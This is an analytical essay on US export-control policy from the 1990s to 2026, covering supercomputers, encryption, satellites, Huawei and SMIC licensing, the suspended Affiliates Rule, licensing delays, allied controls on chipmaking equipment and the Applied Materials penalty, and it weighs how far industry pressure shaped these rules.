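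This freedom also meant that companies now had to judge for themselves whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military. Industry and government officials both told GAO that companies lacked the information to do so in China. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained IBM computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, allegedly after a Hong Kong distributor sold it there without a licence, and was later returned to the United States.

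Congress responded in the annual defence bill of November 1997, which required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, gave the government ten days to object, and ordered officials to visit every such machine after delivery. The law had only a modest effect. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reported that most of 938 proposed exports went ahead without a licence, and that Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 visits required for machines exported in fiscal year 1998. China had allowed no such visits before an agreement in June 1998.

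Suppliers could not get the 1997 requirements repealed, although Clinton recommended it in January 2001. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. But presidents kept raising the thresholds, which they could do after a report to Congress and a waiting period, so the requirements applied to fewer and fewer computers.

### Officials who wanted to "run faster"

In *Trading with the enemy*, Meijer (2016) draws on 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables, and finds that officials had their own reasons for relaxing controls, beyond pressure from companies. Meijer found that the United States could no longer contain China's military technology as it had the Soviet Union's, because it had lost much of its capacity to restrict technology transfers. A group that Meijer calls the "Run Faster" coalition concluded that the country should protect its lead by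 innovating faster than its rivals, and spend less effort on holding them back.

The armed forces had a direct interest in this. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry, who had founded an electronics company in Silicon Valley, told them to buy commercial products wherever possible and stop ordering everything to military specifications. Their equipment then depended on commercial companies' research budgets, which depended on sales. Meijer (2015), in *Actors, Coalitions, and the Making of Foreign Security Policy*, describes the coalition's aim as streamlined controls that would sustain this industrial base and so keep the United States ahead of a rising China. An official could share this aim without caring about any company's profits.

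The coalition's opponents, the "Control Hawks", were mostly in Congress and had allies in think tanks and among former and career Pentagon officials, according to Alter's (2025) review essay, *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*. Alter also notes that Meijer treats business as separate from the coalition. Companies pushed in the same direction as the coalition, but mostly for economic reasons. If Meijer is right, the companies were helping officials who already wanted to relax the controls.

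Alter doubts that the officials' reasoning was new. Critics had called unilateral controls futile in the 1960s, and had pointed to foreign supply since Japan became a major technology exporter in the 1970s. Alter thinks the failures of American policy in the 1970s and 1980s made people more receptive to what were essentially old arguments. Alter also objects that Meijer's portrayal of the pro-trade camp suggests that anyone who opposed controls put profit before security.

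Interviews are also weak evidence of influence because few officials would tell a researcher that they had changed a security rule to please a company. Meijer also did the research when the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense were publicly united behind export control reform, which Alter considers unusual. GAO's audit casts doubt on the idea that the administration weighed security carefully before its 1995 decision. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered information on how foreign governments could use high-performance computers to design nuclear weapons, but the administration didn't use it. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody asked for one. The Energy Department didn't report until June 1998, when it concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, particularly if a treaty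 banned nuclear tests.

The officials may well have believed in running faster. They just did not check what their rivals would do with the computers.

### Encryption, 1996 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Each additional binary digit (bit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key by trial and error takes about 65,000 times as much work as finding a 40-bit one. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days.

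Software companies wanted to sell the same secure product everywhere, but Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to offer a version with weaker encryption abroad than at home. Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, tried a compromise in 1996. The international edition of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the National Security Agency, which then had to find only the other 40.

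The Clinton administration asked for "key recovery" in return for looser export rules. Under key recovery, a third party would hold a copy of each key, and police could obtain it with legal authority. An executive order of November 1996 moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery. The government was using export licences to influence the design of products that Americans would also use at home.

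That bargain ended in stages. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks, insurers and some other users. In September 1999 it announced that it would lift most of the remaining restrictions. Under the rule of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a handful of countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism.

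Companies lobbied hard for looser export controls on encryption and backed a House bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act. By 1999, more than 250 of the House's 435 members had sponsored it. Companies also found legal ways around the controls. The rules did not cover printed material, so the makers of PGP, an encryption program, published its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

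But other people were pushing too. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system violated freedom of speech. In July 1998 the foundation had used a machine it built for less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days, which made it hard to claim that 56 bits were enough for honest users. Foreign competition was also much stronger than it was for supercomputers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. France and Germany both declared that year that their citizens should have strong encryption, and foreign customers had little reason to buy software that American police could open.

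Given the timing, Congress and the courts seem to deserve some credit for the administration's concession in September 1999. That summer the administration faced a bill with majority support and a ruling that might have struck down its rules entirely. By conceding, it kept a review process of its own. The appeals court withdrew the ruling two weeks later to rehear the case, so the government never had to obey it. We can't separate the companies' influence from that of the privacy groups. The groups may have helped most by defending the companies' position on grounds other than revenue.

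### The satellites that went back to the State Department

Satellite makers had similar success at first. They wanted the Commerce Department to license commercial communications satellites because the State Department's munitions rules were slower and stricter, and Clinton completed the transfer in 1996. At the time, American companies were using Chinese rockets, which were cheap but sometimes exploded, to launch satellites.

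After two such failures, in 1995 and 1996, engineers from Hughes and Loral helped investigate the causes. Critics alleged that they had given China information that would also improve its missiles. Both companies denied damaging national security. Critics also linked donations to the Democrats by Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, to Clinton's 1998 approval of another Loral launch. Schwartz and the White House denied any connection, and the Justice Department brought no charges over the donations. Loral settled the technology case in 2002 for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

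The House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate. In October 1998, before the committee reported, Congress used the annual defence bill to return control of all commercial satellite exports to the State Department from March 1999, including exports to allied countries.

The manufacturers had warned that foreigners would stop buying American, and they were largely right. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reports that the controls strengthened European competitors and that the American share of the world market dropped. Alcatel of France, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites without American parts. These needed no American licence and could fly on Chinese rockets. This is close to what Park's model predicts when a ban leaves the buyer with a viable competitor. The law was probably not the only cause of the drop.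 Demand for satellites also collapsed with the telecoms bust of 2001, and with only a few dozen large orders a year, a handful of contracts can change market shares considerably. The manufacturers waited fourteen years for relief, until Congress gave the president power in January 2013 to move satellites back to Commerce. Congress kept the ban on exports to China.

### How much technology explains

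One way to test the computer makers' case is to compare the limits with the growth in chip performance. Processor performance at the time doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months. If the limit of 7,000 MTOPS from October 1995 had risen at that pace, it would have reached between about 60,000 and 125,000 by January 2002. The actual limit was 190,000. Most of the rise after 1995 may therefore have been an adjustment to faster chips, and in the years before 1999 the limit had fallen behind them.

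Two increases went further than that. In 1995 the limit more than quadrupled, from 1,500 to 7,000, on the strength of the Stanford study. In 2002 it rose to 190,000, the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The government expected such servers to be widely available soon, but GAO later found that this had not happened. IT World Canada reports that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed, Unisys, had such a machine, and that Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had none with more than 16 of the chips. GAO blamed inadequate information from the computer industry and called the decision analytically weak. Officials had based the limit on the suppliers' forecast, which could have been wrong without any company misleading them, since manufacturers are often too optimistic about their next product.

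A comparison with satellites shows how much the technology mattered. In May 1999 the Cox committee published findings that criticised exports of both computers and satellites to China. Two months later Clinton raised the limits on computer exports, while satellite exports remained under State Department control. Both industries had a sympathetic president and were involved in a scandal. However, a satellite is a single object worth perhaps $100 million that is launched on a known date, so nobody could claim that it was impossible to control. Procedure also mattered, because the president could raise a computer threshold after notifying Congress but needed a new law to remove satellites from State Department control.

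Cheap processors and freely copied software would have forced much of the relaxation of the 1990s anyway, and many officials wanted it, so industry pressure alone is a poor explanation. Companies most clearly influenced how far and how early the computer limits rose. They had this influence mainly because the government had so little information of its own.

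## The Entity List: licences to supply Huawei and the 2025 rule on affiliates

In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing violations of American sanctions on Iran, which Huawei denied. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and a major customer for American chips. Its suppliers now needed a licence to sell it almost anything, and BIS would normally refuse one. Micron, Intel and others stopped shipping to Huawei. A temporary licence covered little more than the upkeep of existing networks and phones.

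By late June, Micron and Intel had resumed some sales to Huawei without a licence. The listing applied only to goods under American jurisdiction, and the companies had concluded that some of their foreign-made chips fell outside it. A chip made abroad was generally not covered if controlled American content made up no more than 25% of its value. So a $100 memory module made in Asia with $20 of such content could be sold to Huawei without a licence, while an identical module made in Virginia needed one.

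The chipmakers also wanted licences for the products that the listing did cover. At the end of June, after meeting President Xi in Osaka, President Trump said that American companies could supply Huawei with products that raised no great security problem, and mentioned that the companies had been unhappy. The Commerce Department began granting licences that November. Trump had evidently heard the companies' complaints, but he made the concession as part of a trade truce and might have made it anyway.

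BIS restricted the foreign-made chips in 2020 through the foreign direct product rule. In May it applied the rule to chips made anywhere in the world to Huawei's own designs with American software or equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too, ending the workaround after a little over a year. The share of American content no longer mattered, and hardly any advanced factory could do without American tools, so suppliers now needed licences for nearly any chip they wanted to sell Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association protested, but BIS kept the wider rule.

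### What BIS approved

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures that its senior Republican had obtained from BIS. They cover November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, and include SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020. A law firm's summary, Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, gives these totals:

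| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |

Only 163 of the 169 Huawei applications have a listed outcome, so the other six were probably still pending. BIS approved 69% of the applications with an outcome, or 67% of all those it received.

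*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the presumption of denial for SMIC covered only items uniquely required for making chips at 10 nanometres or below, the most advanced kind. Suppliers who applied to sell SMIC older technology were asking for something the policy allowed. Foley Hoag therefore went too far, in SMIC's case, in concluding that the official presumption of denial amounted in practice to a presumption of approval. BIS had also softened the policy for some Huawei products that could not support 5G networks, and Qualcomm announced a licence for 4G phone chips in November 2020. Companies with no chance of a licence had little reason to apply.

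The two denials also understate how often BIS refused, because some of the 48 applications it returned without action were probably refusals in effect. BIS returns an application when information is missing, but an applicant can also ask for it back after learning that officials oppose it.

The dollar figures for approvals are ceilings on sales, usually over four years, and suppliers may sell much less. The two columns also seem to overlap. The denied applications were worth exactly $57,408,002 for Huawei and $57,408,000 for SMIC, so one application probably named both companies, and Huawei's other denial was for $2. BIS said that in many cases neither company was the end user. Adding the two approval totals to get $103 billion of sales would therefore treat ceilings as sales and probably count some licences twice.

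BIS objected to the disclosure, saying that figures for "an arbitrary snapshot in time" risked politicising the process and misrepresenting the agencies' security decisions. BIS had an obvious interest in discouraging such scrutiny, but its warning about timing was fair, because licensing policy changed both during and after the period. In January 2021, midway through the period, the outgoing Trump administration told suppliers including Intel that it was revoking some Huawei licences and intended to reject dozens of applications. The Biden administration stopped approving most new ones around the start of 2023. In May 2024 it revoked the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold Huawei chips for laptops and phones, after Republicans in Congress protested about a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor.

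Not all suppliers benefited from the approvals. Reuters reported in 2024 that AMD, Intel's main rival, had applied in early 2021 to sell Huawei similar laptop chips and had never received an answer. Intel's licence was worth more while AMD had none. The aggregate figures cannot show whether Intel had better access to officials or applied under a more lenient administration.

### Whether lost sales cut research

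Suppliers argue that sales pay for research, so a control that reduces their sales erodes the American lead it is meant to protect. The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that trade with China, lists this among the findings of its 2026 member survey, which reports lost revenue but gives no figures for research spending. Zheng writes in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that badly designed controls reduce "the profits available for research and development".

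CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending at the 30 companies that made up the main American index of chip shares in September 2024. It used executives' statements to investors to identify which companies were hit by the 2019 Huawei listing, the October 2022 chip controls, or neither, and compared spending in the two years before and after each measure. After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% in both the affected and the unaffected companies, while patent filings rose by 21% in the affected companies and 12% in the others. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% in the affected companies and 27% in the others. No executive in the affected group reported a decline in innovation because of the Huawei listing.

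These results are evidence against the claim that controls have already reduced research at the largest chip companies, but they do not show that the controls did no harm. The companies hit in 2022 were selling into the AI boom, which CSIS offers as one possible explanation for the results, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers, and market shares large enough to cushion a loss. An index from 2024 also leaves out companies that had shrunk too much to be included, and executives rarely tell investors that their research is declining.

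Crosignani and colleagues studied a wider group of American suppliers and found that their shares fell by 2.5% relative to the market in the 20 days after BIS restricted a Chinese customer. The lost market value across 156 suppliers came to about $130 billion, or $857 million each on average. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to exporters of similar size in the same industry. Their investment in plant and equipment did not fall significantly, and the researchers did not measure research spending. Within three years the suppliers had not replaced the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

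Part of that loss came from suppliers also dropping Chinese customers that were not on any list and signing up fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared resale to a listed company or future controls. The main estimates from company accounts leave out 17 cases in which the first listing of a customer barely affected the supplier's share price, which probably makes the average loss look larger. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results when they include those cases. Bai and Li, by contrast, found no clear losses among Huawei's suppliers.

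*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a Peking University draft marked "very preliminary", is the paper most favourable to the industry's claim. It finds that American suppliers' shares fell by 2.7% around the time a Chinese customer was listed, and that their revenue and employment fell afterwards. Their patents also declined in value and received fewer citations. Research spending as a share of revenue did not change significantly.

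That last result still implies less money for research, because the same share of a smaller revenue is a smaller sum. If a company that would have earned $10 billion and spent 20% of it on research loses 8.6% of that revenue and keeps the same ratio, it spends $172 million a year less on research than it would have done. Its research spending could still be growing, as in the CSIS data, but more slowly. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. CSIS measured whether research spending grew, while the suppliers argue about how much it would have grown without the controls, which none of these studies measures.

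The patent results are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues infer a patent's dollar value from the rise in the company's share price when the patent is granted, so a company that loses market value will tend to show lower patent values even if its research is as good as before. Citations don't depend on share prices, but they fell across the suppliers' whole industries, including at companies that had lost no listed customer. Liu and colleagues see this as a spillover from the controls, but a general slowdown in those industries would produce much the same pattern.

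Studies of listed Chinese companies suggest that a listing can hurt a company and still push it to do more research. Albertson and colleagues estimate that revenue fell by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, while solvency did not change significantly. They had enough data on only 149 of 1,227 listed firms and required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so the sample leaves out companies that soon failed. The firms in the sample averaged 637 employees before listing, so the results are a poor guide to Huawei.

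Liu and colleagues looked instead at listed companies whose shares trade in China. These companies raised their research spending by 195 to 248 million yuan a year, a large increase from an average of 684 million. They also filed more patents, especially for inventions, and their return on assets did not change. Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies with similar findings on research. One found that Chinese companies exposed to a 2007 American rule spent roughly 50% more on research afterwards. The rise in spending is stronger evidence than the patent counts, which are a crude measure in China because local governments have long subsidised filings.

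Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their existing suppliers in other countries gained revenue. This supports the industry's warning that a unilateral control helps competitors, but it does not show that the control should be loosened. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the authors, argues that an American company's lost sale to Huawei matters less than whether a foreign company makes the sale instead, and that effective controls have to block both American and foreign sales. On that view, the evidence supports bringing allies into the control.

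### The 50% rule

A listed company can get around the Entity List by buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. BIS kept adding Huawei affiliates to the list until April 2022. On September 29, 2025, it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule covers only foreign companies, and that it also applies to those owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

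Ownership adds up across owners and passes down through chains of companies:

- If two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a customer, the rule covers the customer.
- If a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50% of a factory, the rule covers both, although the listed company's share of the factory works out at only 25%.
- If a listed company owns 49% of a customer and appoints its whole board, the rule does not cover the customer automatically, because it counts ownership and not control.

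When several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if that owner has the smaller stake.

Exporters could previously check a customer's name against the government's combined list of restricted parties. Under the new rule they also have to find out who owns the customer, directly or indirectly. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes a new warning sign in the regulations, Red Flag 29, under which an exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) notes that liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing about the listed owner, though BIS may reduce the penalty.

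BIS introduced the rule to stop restricted companies from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, using an ownership test that the Treasury had long applied in its sanctions. Exporters objected mainly to the work involved and to getting only one day's notice. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) says the rule burdened small and medium-sized companies without sophisticated compliance programmes most. The burden came more from checking customers than from applying for licences. When BIS later suspended the rule for a year, it expected to receive only 245 fewer applications, according to PRIA's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*.

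### Why BIS suspended it

The rule was in force for six weeks. On October 9, 2025, China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that day that the United States would pause the rule. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that Washington agreed to suspend the rule in return for China suspending its rare earth restrictions.

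BIS suspended the whole rule and left its text unchanged. If exporters' objections had been decisive, it would probably have changed the parts they objected to, for example by giving them longer to prepare, exempting small companies or raising the ownership threshold. In September 2026 Bessent announced that the trade truce would last until January 10, 2027, and in November BIS extended the suspension to the same date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS expressly did not consider the public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) also credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war.

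Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* points out that the suspension covers affiliates of listed companies everywhere, including those with no connection to China. This fits the account less well, because a concession to Beijing alone could have been limited to affiliates with Chinese owners. Exporters' complaints may explain the wider relief, but suspending the entire rule was also simpler than splitting it by country.

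The industry now cites China's retaliation in its case against the rule, and exporters can tell officials that the rule endangers supplies of rare earths as well as sales. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 85% of companies said that bringing the rule back would have a moderate or severe effect on their business, and 27% reported that licensing delays had already led to Chinese retaliation in their sector, including over rare earths. The exporters' complaints are not enough to explain the suspension, since BIS had kept the rule despite them until China acted, but China's leverage is.

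As of early December 2026, the rule is suspended, and it will take effect again after January 10 unless BIS acts again. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes it as a possible bargaining tool, which gives Washington a reason not to repeal it. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China, too, has extended the pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until January 27. Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do during the suspension. Baker McKenzie says BIS has suspended every change the rule made, while Crowell & Moring says the duty to investigate under Red Flag 29 still applies.

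### Waiting for a licence

Suppliers' main complaint in 2026 was that BIS took too long to decide on licence applications. CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March and received 31 substantive responses, almost all from large companies. Three industry associations distributed the survey but did not fund or design it. Of the respondents, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, against a legal benchmark of 90, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. The median wait was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 for the others, but only seven companies were in the second group.

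The US-China Business Council ran its own survey in July, also with 31 respondents, though some questions received only 20 or 21 answers. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had waited one to two years. Most said that comparable applications used to take one to three months. Zheng also reports that 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of the delays.

Both samples are small, and companies with a grievance were more likely to reply. Official figures show a much smaller slowdown. BIS took an average of 62 days over a licence in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed nearly 20% fewer applications. The samples and the official figures may still be consistent, because the official average includes routine exports to friendly countries and presumably leaves out applications that BIS has not yet decided, which companies complain about most. Marine Link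 quotes an American official who called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, when promised licences for AI chips had not arrived either.

A long delay works like a stricter control, but no rule has to change and no official has to defend a refusal. Some respondents told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders decided on a policy. If so, even large and well-connected companies had been unable to get an answer. BIS has also reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees since 2025, so companies have lost a regular channel to officials.

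Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their licence applications. Smaller exporters are less able to afford this.

The complaints have had more effect in Congress. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require decisions within 90 days and an audit of the licensing process. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* cites the CSIS survey, but says that 78% of respondents reported significant increases in waiting times. That figure includes increases of any size, and 67% called the increase significant.

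## Chipmaking equipment and the gap between American and allied rules

Factories build chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers. Deposition machines add a thin film of material, lithography machines use light to print a circuit pattern on it, and etching machines carve the pattern into the film. A factory repeats these steps dozens of times. McGuire (2025) writes in *Protecting the Foundation* that chipmaking equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and wants the controls tightened.

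Five companies sell 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. Tokyo Electron of Japan mainly makes deposition and etching machines and competes with two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than a type first sold in 2004.

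A government that can stop one of these companies from exporting can hold back another country's whole chip industry, but no government has authority over all five. The United States has no maker of advanced lithography machines, so it needs Dutch cooperation to restrict their export. If it bans exports of deposition and etching machines and Japan does not, orders go to Tokyo Electron. Washington has indirect leverage over the Dutch and Japanese companies because their advanced machines contain parts that only American firms make.

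The equipment makers also depend on China. Their annual reports give these shares of revenue:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| Tokyo Electron | about 30% | about 25% | about 45% | about 40% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

*Financial years end in March for Tokyo Electron, June for Lam and KLA, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.*

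ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. China's share peaked in 2024, well after the main American controls of October 2022. Chinese chipmakers had bought many older machines that were still legal, partly because they feared a later ban, while customers elsewhere were cutting back. By 2024, equipment makers had more to lose from new controls than they had before the first ones.

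### From one blocked machine to the rules of December 2024

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company makes them. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. The machine had too little American content for the United States to stop the sale itself. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and ASML's licence lapsed. ASML lost the sale even though it had a willing customer and the Dutch government had an economic interest in the deal.

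Chinese companies then bought ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They can make advanced chips on the better DUV models by exposing each wafer several times, though this is slower and creates more waste.

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of American machines needed for advanced chips. It also barred all American equipment from Chinese factories that made such chips, and stopped Americans from servicing machines there. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan did not have to, because their governments had not yet adopted similar rules.

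Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in 2023. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did so in September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, DUV models that sharpen the image with a film of water. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) calls the alignment a political success and credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill from joint action against Russia. But the two allies never matched every American rule. For example, they did not forbid their citizens to work in advanced Chinese chip factories.

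Washington closed one of the gaps itself by claiming authority over some of ASML's older immersion machines until the Dutch adopted comparable controls, as CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes. In September 2024 the Dutch updated their rules and took over the licensing of two models, so ASML no longer needed Washington's permission to export them.

In December 2024 the United States extended its equipment controls to foreign-made machines through the foreign direct product rule. BIS acted after learning that foreign subsidiaries of American and allied companies were legally selling equipment to Chinese factories on the Entity List. The new rule covered any controlled machine that contained American parts or a chip made with American technology, which in practice meant all of them. But it exempted exports from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.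 An American company's plant in Singapore now needed a licence to supply a listed Chinese factory, while a Japanese company could ship a similar machine from Japan under Japanese rules.

McGuire compares the American and allied rules as they stood in late 2025:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for advanced chips, anywhere in China | Barred | Barred, except for some DUV machines |
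| Older machines for advanced Chinese factories | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at those factories | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for Chinese equipment makers | Barred for most of them | Allowed, unless made specially for a controlled machine |

McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not sell to more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. ASML sold 90 immersion machines to China in 2024, 70% of all it sold that year, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The tripling is good evidence that the gap favoured the foreign companies, but it does not show that they simply took over American orders, since ASML's lithography machines have no American equivalent and Chinese chipmakers were expanding anyway.

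### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

American companies had worried since 2020 about losing Chinese customers to foreign rivals. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had bought 180 machines from Applied Materials since 2016 for about $1.4 billion. The ones Applied made in Gloucester, Massachusetts, were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

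According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company's trade staff expected new limits on sales to customers such as SMIC in spring 2020 and began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly assemble the machines and ship them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish them, test them and send them to China. On September 25, BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

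Applied asked BIS for licences and expanded the Korean operation at the same time, because it feared that a delay or refusal would send SMIC to foreign competitors. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026), more than $1 billion a year in revenue was at risk. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied sent SMIC equipment for 54 ion implanters from South Korea without a licence. The equipment was worth about $126 million, including two attempted shipments.

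Applied's trade staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, so American rules did not apply to them. They had borrowed this test from customs law, and BIS answered that export control law contains no such test. Production had begun in the United States, nearly all the remaining parts came from there, and Applied used the process only for SMIC, so the machines were still American. The 25% threshold for American content did not help Applied, because it applies only to foreign-made goods.

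In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $252.5 million. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows, and the second-highest BIS had ever imposed, according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The disk-drive maker Seagate paid the highest, $300 million, in 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive. Applied also agreed to audits of its compliance programme. The staff and executives responsible had left the company. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) calls the case a sign of BIS's continued focus on chip technology and the routing of supplies.

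Applied's size did not reduce its fine, but the penalty came three and a half years after the last attempted shipment and amounted to about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue. BIS could have barred Applied from exporting, but it suspended a three-year ban, which will apply only if the company breaks the settlement. BIS had reason not to use its harshest sanction, because a ban would almost certainly have seriously damaged a company that earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, and American chip factories rely on Applied's machines. Applied said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action, according to Particle News' *Applied Materials to Pay $252.5 Million to Settle US Export-Control Case*.

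If the profit on a forbidden sale is 40% of the price and the maximum fine is twice the price, the sale is profitable on average as long as the chance of being fined is below 20%. This rough calculation assumes the 40% margin and leaves out legal costs, lost jobs and the risk of an export ban. Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter sales that are hard to detect.

Applied also has a fairness argument. ArentFox Schiff complains in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* that BIS rejected the customs test without offering a clear standard of its own. Wiggin and Dana think it uncertain how the rules would apply to a company that ships only loose parts and does all the assembly abroad. The foreign-made chips that Intel and Micron kept selling to Huawei in 2019 are not a close parallel, because Applied had moved the last part of an American production line to keep one restricted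 customer.

### Equal rules or weaker ones

American equipment makers have complained for years that the controls block sales that foreign companies can still make. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Applied, Lam and KLA had told officials the rules were hurting American companies without holding China back as intended. Washington could address this complaint by getting allies to tighten their rules, which would further restrict China's access to equipment, or by loosening its own, which would expand that access.

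Suppose a Chinese factory plans to spend $100 million on etching machines, and either an American or a Japanese company could fill the whole order. Without controls, the factory would buy $60 million of the machines from the American company and $40 million from the Japanese one (the figures are invented).

| Controls | American sales | Japanese sales | Machines the factory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
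| None | $60 million | $40 million | All |
| American ban only | None | $100 million | All |
| American and Japanese bans | None | None | None |

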